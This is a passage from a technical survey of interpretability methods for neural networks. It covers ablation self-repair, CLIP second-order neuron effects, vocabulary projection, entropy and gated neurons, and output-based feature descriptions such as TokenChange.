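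Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the supposed backups were counteracting the main component all along. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the true-or-false verdict. They moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on the other, and measured what later units contributed at each step. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the backup switches on, whereas a unit that erases the main component's effect should respond in proportion to the change.

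Most of the later units responded in proportion. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten testable heads also responded linearly, and all seven counteracted the signal.

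This is decent evidence that erasure is common, but Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, rather than a random sample. They also tested the four larger models on only one task. As they acknowledge, a good fit at intermediate steps shows only that the response is smooth.

Layers also oppose each other when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite vectors, and 0 unrelated ones). Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. The next layer reversed some directions almost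 completely and reinforced others. If a unit writes in a reversed direction, its direct effect describes a contribution that the next layer largely removes.

Patrawala and colleagues say this correction may be a separate mechanism from self-repair under ablation. They didn't find the correction in GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented, which is some evidence that the two are separate.

When explaining a single unit, it makes sense to measure both its direct and total effects. If they agree, either can support the description. If the total effect is much smaller, increasing the unit's activation as well as reducing it helps distinguish backup from erasure, and repeating the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor frozen shows how much of the difference is due to rescaling.

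### The second-order effect in CLIP

In the image model CLIP, a neuron's direct and total effects both turn out to be uninformative. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and captions to vectors in one shared space. Training gives matching pairs a high cosine similarity. To classify a picture, CLIP encodes a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each category and picks the category whose vector is closest to the picture's. The image encoder's output is therefore directly comparable with text, which is convenient for writing output-based explanations.

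Gandelsman and colleagues studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, mainly the 12-layer ViT-B-32. The encoder cuts the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the patches. The encoder multiplies the class token's final vector by a projection matrix $P$ to get the output.

This design makes the direct effect nearly useless. A neuron's activations on the patches can reach the output only if attention carries them to the class token, and the direct effects of the feed-forward layers are almost the same for every image. The total effect is hard to interpret because many neurons encode the same concept, so when one is removed, others compensate.

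The second-order effect takes three steps to derive. Let $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on token $i$ of image $I$, and let $w^{l,n}$ be its output weights. The neuron adds to token $i$ the vector

$$e_i^{l,n} = p_i^{l,n}(I)\, w^{l,n}$$

In a later layer $l'$, attention head $h$ gives token $i$ the weight $a_i^{l',h}(I)$ and multiplies its vector by the fixed matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$. The head therefore passes on to the class token

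$$\sum_i a_i^{l',h}(I)\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, e_i^{l,n}$$

Substituting the first expression into the second, multiplying by $P$ and summing over heads and later layers gives the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\, a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\, W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w^{l,n}\big)$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image: how active the neuron is on a token, weighted by how much the head attends to that token. The second bracket is a direction in the output space that depends only on the weights. For instance, if the neuron's activations on three tokens are 0, 5 and 1, and a head gives those tokens weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the neuron contributes 3.3 times its direction for that head. (The real model also has LayerNorm steps, whose scale varies with the image. Gandelsman and colleagues include them in their experiments,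 so the direction is strictly fixed only in this simplified formula.)

Each head has its own direction, so under the formula a neuron can push the output in different directions on different images. Only experiments can show whether a neuron has one main direction, and so could have one description.

### What the experiments found

To see which neurons matter, the team replaced the second-order effects of a whole layer with their mean over about 5,000 ImageNet images, then measured CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. These layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, as expected if the attention layers pass on the neurons' outputs. In a larger model, ViT-L-14, the drops in accuracy were smaller and more spread out across layers.

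The second-order effects were also sparse. When Gandelsman and colleagues kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and used the average everywhere else, accuracy barely changed. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of photographs account for only about a tenth of what a ResNet-50 channel does. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because their measure also counts tiny changes, while Gandelsman and colleagues tested which effects the classifier's accuracy depends on.

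For each neuron, they next computed the first principal component of its largest second-order effects, which is the single direction that captures the most variance. They then replaced every effect with a multiple of that direction plus a constant. This barely reduced accuracy in any layer, so in this model one direction per neuron is a good approximation for classification.

The comparison with total effects used layer 9 of ViT-B-32:

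| | ImageNet accuracy after mean-ablating the layer | Variance explained by first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order effect | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Gandelsman and colleagues plot the accuracy without ablation but give no figure for it, so the table lets us compare the two rows but not calculate the exact loss for either. They attribute the smaller loss for total effects to self-repair, since the later layers run again and compensate. That is plausible, but removing only the second-order effects also leaves in place everything that later layers computed from the same neurons, a combination the network would never reach by itself. Some of the extra damage may come from that mismatch, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

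The variance figures matter more for explanation. A direction that captures 11% of the variance in a neuron's total effect is a poor basis for describing it. For the second-order effect, the direction captures 48.2%, so a description would still miss more than half of the variance, though the missing part seems to matter little for classification.

### From a direction to a set of texts

Because the direction $r_n^l$ lies in the space that CLIP shares between images and text, it can be approximated by a weighted sum of text vectors:

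$$r_n^l \approx \sum_j \gamma_j^{l,n}\, M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here $M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$ is CLIP's vector for text $t_j$, and all but $m$ of the weights $\gamma_j^{l,n}$ are zero. The team found the texts with orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the text that best matches the direction, then repeatedly picks the text that best matches what remains unexplained, refitting all the weights after each choice. The candidate texts were the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT.

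One neuron in layer 9 got "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent" as its top words, and "Picture with falling snowflakes" as its top description. Another got "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed both cars and boats. Weights can also be negative, which means the neuron pushes the output away from a text, as when a neuron for wooden objects had a negative weight on "swelling".

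Four texts per neuron give a readable label but approximate the direction of the neuron's effect poorly. When Gandelsman and colleagues reconstructed a layer's effects from the texts alone, classification accuracy approached the original only with 128 texts per neuron. Full descriptions did better than single words when there were few texts, but the difference disappeared when there were many.

Approximating a neuron's direction probably takes so many texts for two reasons. A polysemantic neuron's direction mixes unrelated concepts, and even for a simple neuron, the pool may contain no phrase whose embedding points in exactly the right direction. If four texts have embeddings at right angles to one another, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the neuron's direction, together they account for 4 × 0.3², or 36%, of its squared length.

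A four-phrase summary therefore names the largest components of what a neuron writes and leaves out many smaller ones. "Yacht, cabriolet" can be read as "this neuron pushes the output towards yachts and cabriolets, among other things", and the wider sets of top images do show concepts that the four phrases miss. With 128 texts, the algorithm has so many adjustable weights and tens of thousands of candidates that it could fit many directions quite well, so an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that each text names something the neuron really does.

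Two practical checks provide some independent support. One is segmentation, marking which pixels of a photograph belong to an object. The team chose the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the object's name and averaged their activations over the image. This method scored 59.0 on mean intersection over union, the same overlap ratio as in Network Dissection, slightly above the 58.1 of the best earlier method.

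The other check tested whether the descriptions predict CLIP's mistakes. If one neuron writes towards two unrelated concepts, a picture of the first may push CLIP towards the second. The team generated images based on such overlaps for five pairs of categories. CLIP took dogs for deer in 22.7 of 100 images, and was wrong in 5.3 to 8.0 of 100 for the other four pairs. With descriptions derived from total effects, the figures were 6.3 for dogs and deer and at most 2.8 for the other pairs. For birds and frogs, the difference from a baseline that used no neurons (8.0 against 5.0) was within the variation between runs. The second-order descriptions therefore carry information about the output, though most of the images did not cause the intended mistake.

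The method holds the attention weights fixed, so it misses any neuron that works by changing queries or keys, and thus which positions a head attends to. It also ignores interactions between neurons, in the same layer or in different ones, so it misses effects that pass through later feed-forward layers.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

Not every CLIP model has one direction per neuron. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) studies CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a type of convolutional network. These encoders apply a ReLU after every block, so the contributions of earlier layers don't simply add up in the output. Only the last layer feeds directly into an attention step, and the method works only there.

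When Bu and Gandelsman approximated each neuron's contribution by one direction, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions it reached only 70.0%. They therefore split each neuron's contribution by attention head, and with one direction per neuron-head pair, accuracy stayed at 70.7%. This is unsurprising because a pair's contribution is an attention-weighted activation multiplied by one fixed row of the head's matrix, so it can hardly have more than one direction. The accuracy loss for whole neurons is more informative. It shows that different heads map the same neuron's activation to different directions.

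Splitting neurons this way produces many pairs, but few matter much. Keeping the top 20% and mean-ablating the others reduced accuracy by about 5%. The pairs also gave better segmentation than an earlier method for ResNet-based CLIP. On a harder dataset with many categories, they scored 26.2 and the earlier method scored 22.8, although the best method for transformer-based CLIP scored 40.1.

Some neuron-head pairs are more specific than the neuron alone. One neuron has its largest effect on pictures of butterflies, but its largest effect through one head is on pictures of clothing with butterflies on it. The pair's top text was "butterfly", with "roses" and "grizzlies" far behind, and none of these suggested clothing. Bu and Gandelsman found the narrower meaning by looking at the images. Many pairs are also still polysemantic, so a unit with a single output direction may not represent a single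 concept.

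## Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

A neuron's direct effect on the logits depends on its activation and its output weights, which are fixed after training. Anyone with the model's parameters can therefore work out which tokens' logits the neuron raises or lowers without running any text through the model. This takes one matrix multiplication per neuron, so it is usually the first thing to try.

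### Vocabulary projection, step by step

Start with the neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}$, apply the final LayerNorm, then multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{w})$$

The result has one score for every token in the vocabulary. When the activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and have a language model turn them into a description.

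When the model runs, LayerNorm divides by a number that depends on everything in the residual stream, so this number can't be calculated from one neuron's weights alone. The division changes the size of the scores but not their order. LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned scale and, in many models, adds a learned shift. The scales do affect the order, and researchers often multiply them into $W_U$ beforehand. The shift is the same for every neuron, so it is best to leave it out.

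As an example, take a residual stream with two entries, ignore LayerNorm, and let the neuron's output weights be (1, −2). The token vector for "war" is (2, 0), so its score is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 0 = 2. An activation of 1.5 multiplies every score by 1.5.

| Token | Token vector | Score | Change in logit | Probability, starting logits all equal | Probability, starting logits −6, 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
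| war | (2, 0) | 2 | +3 | 33% → 90% | 0.03% → 0.3% |
| peace | (−1, 1) | −3 | −4.5 | 33% → 0.05% | 12% → 0.07% |
| the | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | +0.75 | 33% → 10% | 88% → 99.6% |

The neuron makes the same addition in both cases, but only in the first does "war" become likely. Geva and colleagues explain why in their 2022 paper. If $a$ is the activation and $s_t$ is the score of token $t$, then

$$p_{\text{after}}(t) \propto p_{\text{before}}(t)\cdot e^{a s_t}$$

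The neuron multiplies the probability of "war" by $e^3$, or about 20, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This makes "war" the most likely token if it started at a third, but leaves it negligible if it started at 0.03%. In the second case, the visible changes are that "peace" falls to almost zero and "the" gains probability. The top token in a projection is therefore not always the one whose probability changes most.

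### Whether the tokens form a concept

Geva and colleagues also tested whether people could make sense of these lists. They sampled ten neurons per layer from GPT-2 and from the 16-layer Wikipedia model. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

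The students could assign 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. For the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. The difference was proportionally larger for concepts based on meaning, which covered 24.9% of tokens for GPT-2's neurons and 4% for random vectors. The output weights clearly contain some structure, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no concept, and people who look for a pattern in 30 random words will often find one. It is therefore worth projecting a few random vectors too before believing a label. The students probably also missed some patterns, because the lists came without context and took 8.5 minutes each.

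*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) applies the method to transformer parameters in general, not just neurons, and to changes in those parameters. After GPT-2 was further trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, projecting the weight changes yielded words that express sentiment.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The top and bottom tokens are only a small part of a projection. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used the distribution of all the scores to sort neurons into classes. A prediction neuron makes a coherent set of tokens more likely and has little effect on most others. One of their examples promotes numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron makes such a set less likely, for instance tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary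 in two, for example by making tokens that begin with a space more likely and the rest less likely.

Three statistics separate the classes. Variance measures how widely the scores spread, skew shows whether the longer tail points up or down, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3). Here are three invented neurons in a model with 1,000 tokens:

| Neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
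|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: raises 10 tokens by 5 | 0.25 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Suppression: lowers 10 tokens by 5 | 0.25 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Partition: raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 medium, trained from different random starting points. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. The late layers therefore also do a lot of suppressing, which corrects Geva and colleagues' view that feed-forward layers build predictions mainly by promoting concepts.

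Suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is most active just before a year. Its input-based explanation would be something like "fires before years", and someone who relied on that and increased its activation to get more years would get fewer. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many of them together keep the model's confidence at a sensible level.

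The paper mainly studies "universal" neurons, which fire on the same inputs in all five copies. Only 1–5% of neurons qualified. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of the three classes, but the projections of many other neurons show no such clear pattern. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which also used five GPT-2 models, tested causal effects by ablating universal neurons. This significantly increased the loss and the KL divergence, and the neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output. Prediction neurons are rare that early in the network, so a neuron can strongly affect the output without promoting a recognisable set of tokens.

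### Neurons that regulate confidence

In the last layer of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose weights were among the largest in the model, yet whose projection onto the vocabulary had the lowest variance of all, meaning it hardly favoured any token over another. Training penalises large weights, so weights this large probably do something useful. They called it an entropy neuron because raising its activation made the model's predictions more spread out.

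*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. An entropy neuron writes to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. This increases the residual stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. The logits move closer together, which lowers the model's confidence but mostly leaves the order of the tokens unchanged.

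Suppose the stream has length 3 and the logits of three tokens are 5, 2.5 and 0. The neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, so the neuron's projection is zero for every token. The stream's new length is 5. If we treat LayerNorm as division by length, every logit shrinks to three fifths of its value, giving 3, 1.5 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 92% to 79%.

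Stolfo and colleagues split the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small into 768 independent directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies each one. Surprisingly for a trained model, the amplification drops to almost nothing around direction 755. All six entropy neurons they examined write almost entirely into the directions after that.

Stolfo and colleagues also measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm. On 25,600 tokens of web text, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, first letting the LayerNorm divisor change and then holding it at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the divisor held fixed, in some cases a small fraction of the total. These neurons sit in the last layer, so no later layer could have caused the difference.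 They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

These neurons seem to keep the model from being overconfident. When a passage appears twice in a row, GPT-2's predictions become very confident during the second copy. Capping one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first copy made them even more confident, cutting their entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. "Makes the model's predictions less confident when text repeats" would be a good output-based explanation, but no list of tokens could express it. Even that description has exceptions, since Gurnee and colleagues saw cases where raising an entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

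Stolfo and colleagues describe a second type, token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in text. The projection contains this pattern, but it shows up only if we compare the full list of scores with token frequencies. The top 50 tokens alone might look like a random collection of rare words. The sign is also easy to misread. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the ordinary frequencies of words rather than further from them, because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

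### Why projection works badly in early layers

Vocabulary projection shows only a neuron's direct effect on the output, and McGrath and colleagues found almost no direct effect in early layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions written from projected tokens against the model's steered output, and found that the match was worst for early layers and improved with depth. The graduate students found concepts in neurons from every layer of GPT-2, but a coherent list of tokens from an early layer may still describe very little of what the neuron does.

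Gurnee and colleagues describe an early neuron that acts on an attention head. Heads in GPT-2 often put all their attention on the first token of the text. For the median head in GPT-2 medium, the first token's contribution is about 19 times smaller than that of other tokens, so attending only to it nearly switches the head off. To find neurons that cause this, they multiplied each neuron's output weights by the head's query matrix and the first token's key, instead of by the unembedding matrix. When they deleted the contribution of one high-scoring neuron in layer 4 from the input to a head in layer 5, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

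The weights can reveal what an early neuron does if we compare them with the right later component. But an early neuron has thousands of later components, and the weights don't show which of them matter on real text.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The original GPT-2 neurons have one set of input weights, but many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's input, the activation is

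$$a = \text{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\times(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU that lets slightly negative values through; Gemma uses a similar function. Because the second factor can have either sign, the activation can be strongly negative, and the neuron then subtracts a multiple of its output weights from the residual stream. Suppose the "war" neuron from the worked example were gated, with a first product of 1 and a second of −2. Its activation would be Swish(1) × (−2) ≈ 0.73 × (−2) = −1.46, so the logit of "war" would fall by 2.9 and that of "peace" would rise by 4.4. The output weights alone therefore don't determine which end of a gated neuron's projection is promoted.

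The input weights help with this. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compare the direction of a neuron's output weights with its two reading directions. They count two directions as similar if the cosine between them is above 0.5, and as opposite if it is below −0.5. For the gate only the size of the cosine matters, which leaves six classes:

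| | Output similar or opposite to gate | Output unrelated to gate |
|---|---|---|
| Output similar to input weights | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Output opposite to input weights | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Output unrelated to input weights | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron detects a direction in the residual stream and adds more of it, while a depletion neuron removes some of it. The conditional versions do the same, but only when the separate gate direction is also present. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, and the amount and sign depend on the other input. An orthogonal output neuron writes along a direction unrelated to either input direction.

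Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons, and half of those in layers 7 to 11, wrote along a direction that they also read. More than 80% of this group were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical cosine between input and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. In GPT-2, however, the depletion-like neurons were mostly in early layers, so conclusions drawn from older models may not hold for gated ones.

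This comparison suggests when an input-based explanation can stand in for an output-based one. For an enrichment neuron, the input-based explanation is a reasonable first guess at the neuron's effect on the output, and for a depletion neuron the guess should be reversed. It is only a guess because cosines close to 1 almost never occur, and a cosine of 0.5 means that the two directions are 60 degrees apart, so a neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin".

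A low cosine between a neuron's gate and input weights can also mislead, because both vectors can still be similar to the same token's vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) represents a token, a neuron with those two vectors as its gate and input weights checks for that token twice, and its activation is strongly positive only when both checks succeed. Gerstner and Schütze found several such neurons and call this pattern double checking.

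On particular inputs, a neuron's effect can also differ from what its class implies. One neuron in OLMo-7B is a depletion neuron for the word "again". But when "again" is only weakly present, the gate value is slightly negative, which flips the sign of the activation, and the neuron reinforces the word. Gerstner and Schütze chose case studies that were easy to interpret, all from the last few layers. They suggest that enrichment neurons add related facts to the model's representation of a concept, but they hadn't yet run the ablations that would test this.

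### Weight-based and circuit-based descriptions

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to write descriptions from weights on a large scale. They used transcoders, which are like SAEs except that they learn to imitate a whole feed-forward layer. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which reads the layer's input, and a decoder vector, which writes to the residual stream. The weight-based connection between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

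The first method, WeightLens, takes a feature and projects its encoder vector onto the model's input tokens and its decoder vector onto the output tokens. It keeps only tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It then finds features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to the current one and adds their tokens to the list of candidate triggers. Finally, it runs each candidate through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature.

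The last step was necessary. For example, one feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest weights into it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The feature gets much of its signal from a layer-18 feature that does respond to "all". After this check, 58.8% of features in GPT-2 still had a description, as did 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the other features depend on context, so no single token reliably activates them.

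No equally simple check exists for the tokens on the output side. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say these may be noisy and treat them as optional. They tested descriptions with and without output tokens on about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2B. Their faithfulness score measures whether changing a feature's activation changes how often the described concept appears in the output. In the last layer, descriptions with output tokens scored 0.15 and those without scored 0.14. In the nine other layers they report, no method, including the standard ones based on activating text, scored above 0.07.

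These scores don't show that the output tokens are wrong. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that steering one transcoder feature rarely changes the text much, because other features have similar effects, so even a perfect description might score badly. But the experiment gives no evidence that projected tokens make a description more faithful.

Their second method, CircuitLens, uses the weights but also needs text. The model continues a passage after a feature fires, and CircuitLens estimates how much the feature contributed to each new token. The estimate multiplies the feature's activation by its decoder vector, by a matrix for the route through later layers, and by the new token's unembedding vector. The attention patterns and nonlinear steps stay fixed at their values on that text, so the estimate includes indirect paths as well as the direct one but misses any change in how later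 layers respond.

For example, this method shows that one layer-21 feature, which fires on words such as "on", contributes to the phrases "the basis of" and "based on" over several tokens. A projection scores only single tokens, so it would not show the phrases. As expected, features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the generated text. The method is much slower than projection. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features took about 8 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues estimate that following 15 generated tokens would take another 12 hours.

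### What the weights can establish about cause

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call vocabulary projection "correlative", in contrast to methods that intervene on the model. The label is slightly misleading for last-layer neurons, because projection calculates one causal path exactly and doesn't correlate anything across data. For these neurons, it omits only the change in the LayerNorm divisor. Stolfo and colleagues found that this change made no significant difference for random last-layer neurons, so for most of them the projection, multiplied by the activation, should predict the effect of an ablation well. Entropy neurons are the exception, and we can identify them in advance from their large weights and flat projections.

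The same calculation supports a much weaker claim about a neuron in an earlier layer. If the "war" neuron were in layer 3, later layers might erase or change what it writes, and its output weights wouldn't show whether they did. In any layer, the weights also don't show how often the neuron fires, how strongly, or on which texts. A neuron with a clear list of tokens may almost never fire, or may fire only where those tokens have no chance of coming next. The list is best treated as a prediction that raising the neuron's activation will raise those tokens' logits. A few runs of the model are enough to check this.

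## Writing a description from measured changes in output

TokenChange uses a few runs of the model to measure what a neuron or SAE feature does to the output, whereas a projected token list only predicts it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamp the neuron or feature on 32 random 32-token prompts from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and average each vocabulary token's logit change over all 1,024 positions. A language model, called the explainer model, then writes the description from the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

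The election feature promotes words like "week" and "year". GPT-4o mini, the explainer, described it as concerning time periods, particularly weeks and weekends, along with some programming or markup elements. The part about programming probably comes from stray tokens in the list.

### What the average hides

Suppose that clamping a feature raises the logit of "war" by 3.0 after "trade" and by 2.0 after "bidding", but lowers it by 0.5 after "garden". The mean change is +1.5. Two other tokens could have the same mean for quite different reasons:

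| Token | After "trade" | After "bidding" | After "garden" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | +3.0 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| conflict | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| tariff | +4.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |

TokenChange ranks all three equally, though only "conflict" rises everywhere. Random prompts make the problem worse, because few positions follow a word like "trade". If "war" rises by 2.5 at 20 of the 1,024 positions and falls by 0.5 at the rest, its mean change is −0.44. The explainer's input might then list "war" among the lowered tokens, or not include it at all.

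Recording how often each token's logit rose, and where it rose most, takes no extra runs. Subtracting the average change over the whole vocabulary also helps, because a token can become more likely even when its logit falls. For example, "war" becomes more likely if its logit falls by 1 while every other logit falls by 2.

### Cost and causal standing

TokenChange requires a separate clamped run of the model for every unit, while projection requires none. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing all the feed-forward neurons in Gemma-2 2B takes 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations from activating texts, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ from projection and 9.9 × 10¹³ from TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks far too low. The estimate for activating texts covers 3.2 million tokens. At the same rate, 9.9 × 10¹³ operations would cover only about 8,000 tokens, or eight runs of the 32 prompts, but the model has about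 240,000 of these neurons.

At 1,024 tokens per neuron, TokenChange reaches 3.2 million tokens after 3,125 neurons. It therefore takes less compute than collecting activating texts when describing a few hundred neurons, but not when describing a whole model, unless the text collection is much larger than the one in the estimate. Projection takes much less compute than either method.

The extra computation measures the unit's total effect on the logits, including cases where later layers erase or redirect what the unit writes. This matters most for units in early layers. The causal claim is still narrow. Clamping this unit at this value, on text like this, raises the logits of these tokens on average. The final description is the explainer's guess at what 40 tokens have in common, not a measurement.

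Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that TokenChange descriptions were often similar to those from projection. A reasonable approach is to project every unit first and use TokenChange only for early layers and for units that someone intends to steer.

### What the explainer doesn't know

In their published prompt for token lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the explainer one list of tokens "related to a specific vector" and ask for a common theme. The prompt doesn't show which tokens rose and which fell, and they acknowledge that they didn't separate promotion from suppression. A neuron that makes years less likely could therefore get the same description, "years", as one that makes them more likely. An easy fix is to put promoted and suppressed tokens under separate headings, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues do in their prompt.

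Some effects can't be described by a list of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention positional features, which depend on a token's position in the text. Entropy neurons are another example. The logits they lower most belong to whichever tokens were likely at each position, so the averaged list may look like a set of common words.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that their output-based descriptions are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, especially when the prompt is long, although the alternative wordings they tried for projection brought no significant improvement.

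### Combining input and output evidence

A single description can cover both what activates a unit and what the unit does to the output. In the approach Gur-Arieh and colleagues call Ensemble Raw, the explainer receives the five texts that activate the unit most, with an activation for each token, and the list of output tokens. It then writes one or two sentences about what triggers the unit and what the unit does. In Ensemble Concat, each method produces its own description and the descriptions are joined. Ensemble Raw generally did better on tests of what activates a unit, and Ensemble Concat generally did better on tests of its effect. Asking a language model to summarise the separate descriptions did worse than either.

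Pooling the evidence allows the explainer to identify a connection, such as "promotes war in business settings", but also to omit half of the evidence without any indication. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' prompt permits this by allowing the explainer to ignore incoherent tokens. A joined description keeps both halves, but the reader must work out the connection, and "Business competition. War." is unhelpful unless each half is labeled.

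How much a combined description adds depends on how often the two sides differ. The comparison of 100 Gemma-2 features gives a rough idea. It covered 50 features from feed-forward layers and 50 from the residual stream, and compared descriptions from activating texts with descriptions from projection. (Gur-Arieh and colleagues left out TokenChange because its descriptions were so similar.)

| Relation | Share | Example |
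|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions concern genres of storytelling |
| Complementary | 23% | Fires on political events, promotes units of time |
| Output more general | 23% | Promotes birdwatching in general, fires on something narrower |
| Unrelated | 13% | Fires on notable places and organisations, promotes words about self-reflection |

Requiring descriptions to pass both tests probably inflates the first row, since an input description that also predicts the output is more likely to agree with the output description. The 41% is also uncertain by about 10 points either way because the sample size is 100.

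*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found less agreement in another sample of Gemma-2 features. The input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the features that had reliable descriptions of both. This study used different categories and a language model as the judge, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In both studies, however, a single label would have been wrong or incomplete for more than half of the features.

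### Waking "dead" features

Output-based methods can describe a feature that no text in the reference data activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether such a description could also help find an input that activates the feature. They took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, listed as dead. They built 1,600 prompts for each feature, of which 150 were sentences a language model wrote to match the feature's descriptions and 1,450 were combinations of one to 32 tokens from its output lists. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

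This revived 85 features from feed-forward layers and 491 from the residual stream, or 31% of the total. These counts are safer to quote than the paper's rates of 9.1% and 62%, which don't fit its description of an equal split. With 925 features of each type, the rates would be 9.2% and 53%. The published rates would require groups of about 934 and 792, which add up to only 1,726 features instead of 1,850, and the appendix on the experiment doesn't explain the difference.

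For 423 of the 576 revived features, a prompt of just the start-of-text marker and one token from the list was enough. The written sentences revived 70.

One of the better examples is a layer-23 feature whose projection-based description was "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". A line about player agency and branching narratives activated it, and amplifying the feature made the model write about unbalanced games and new consoles.

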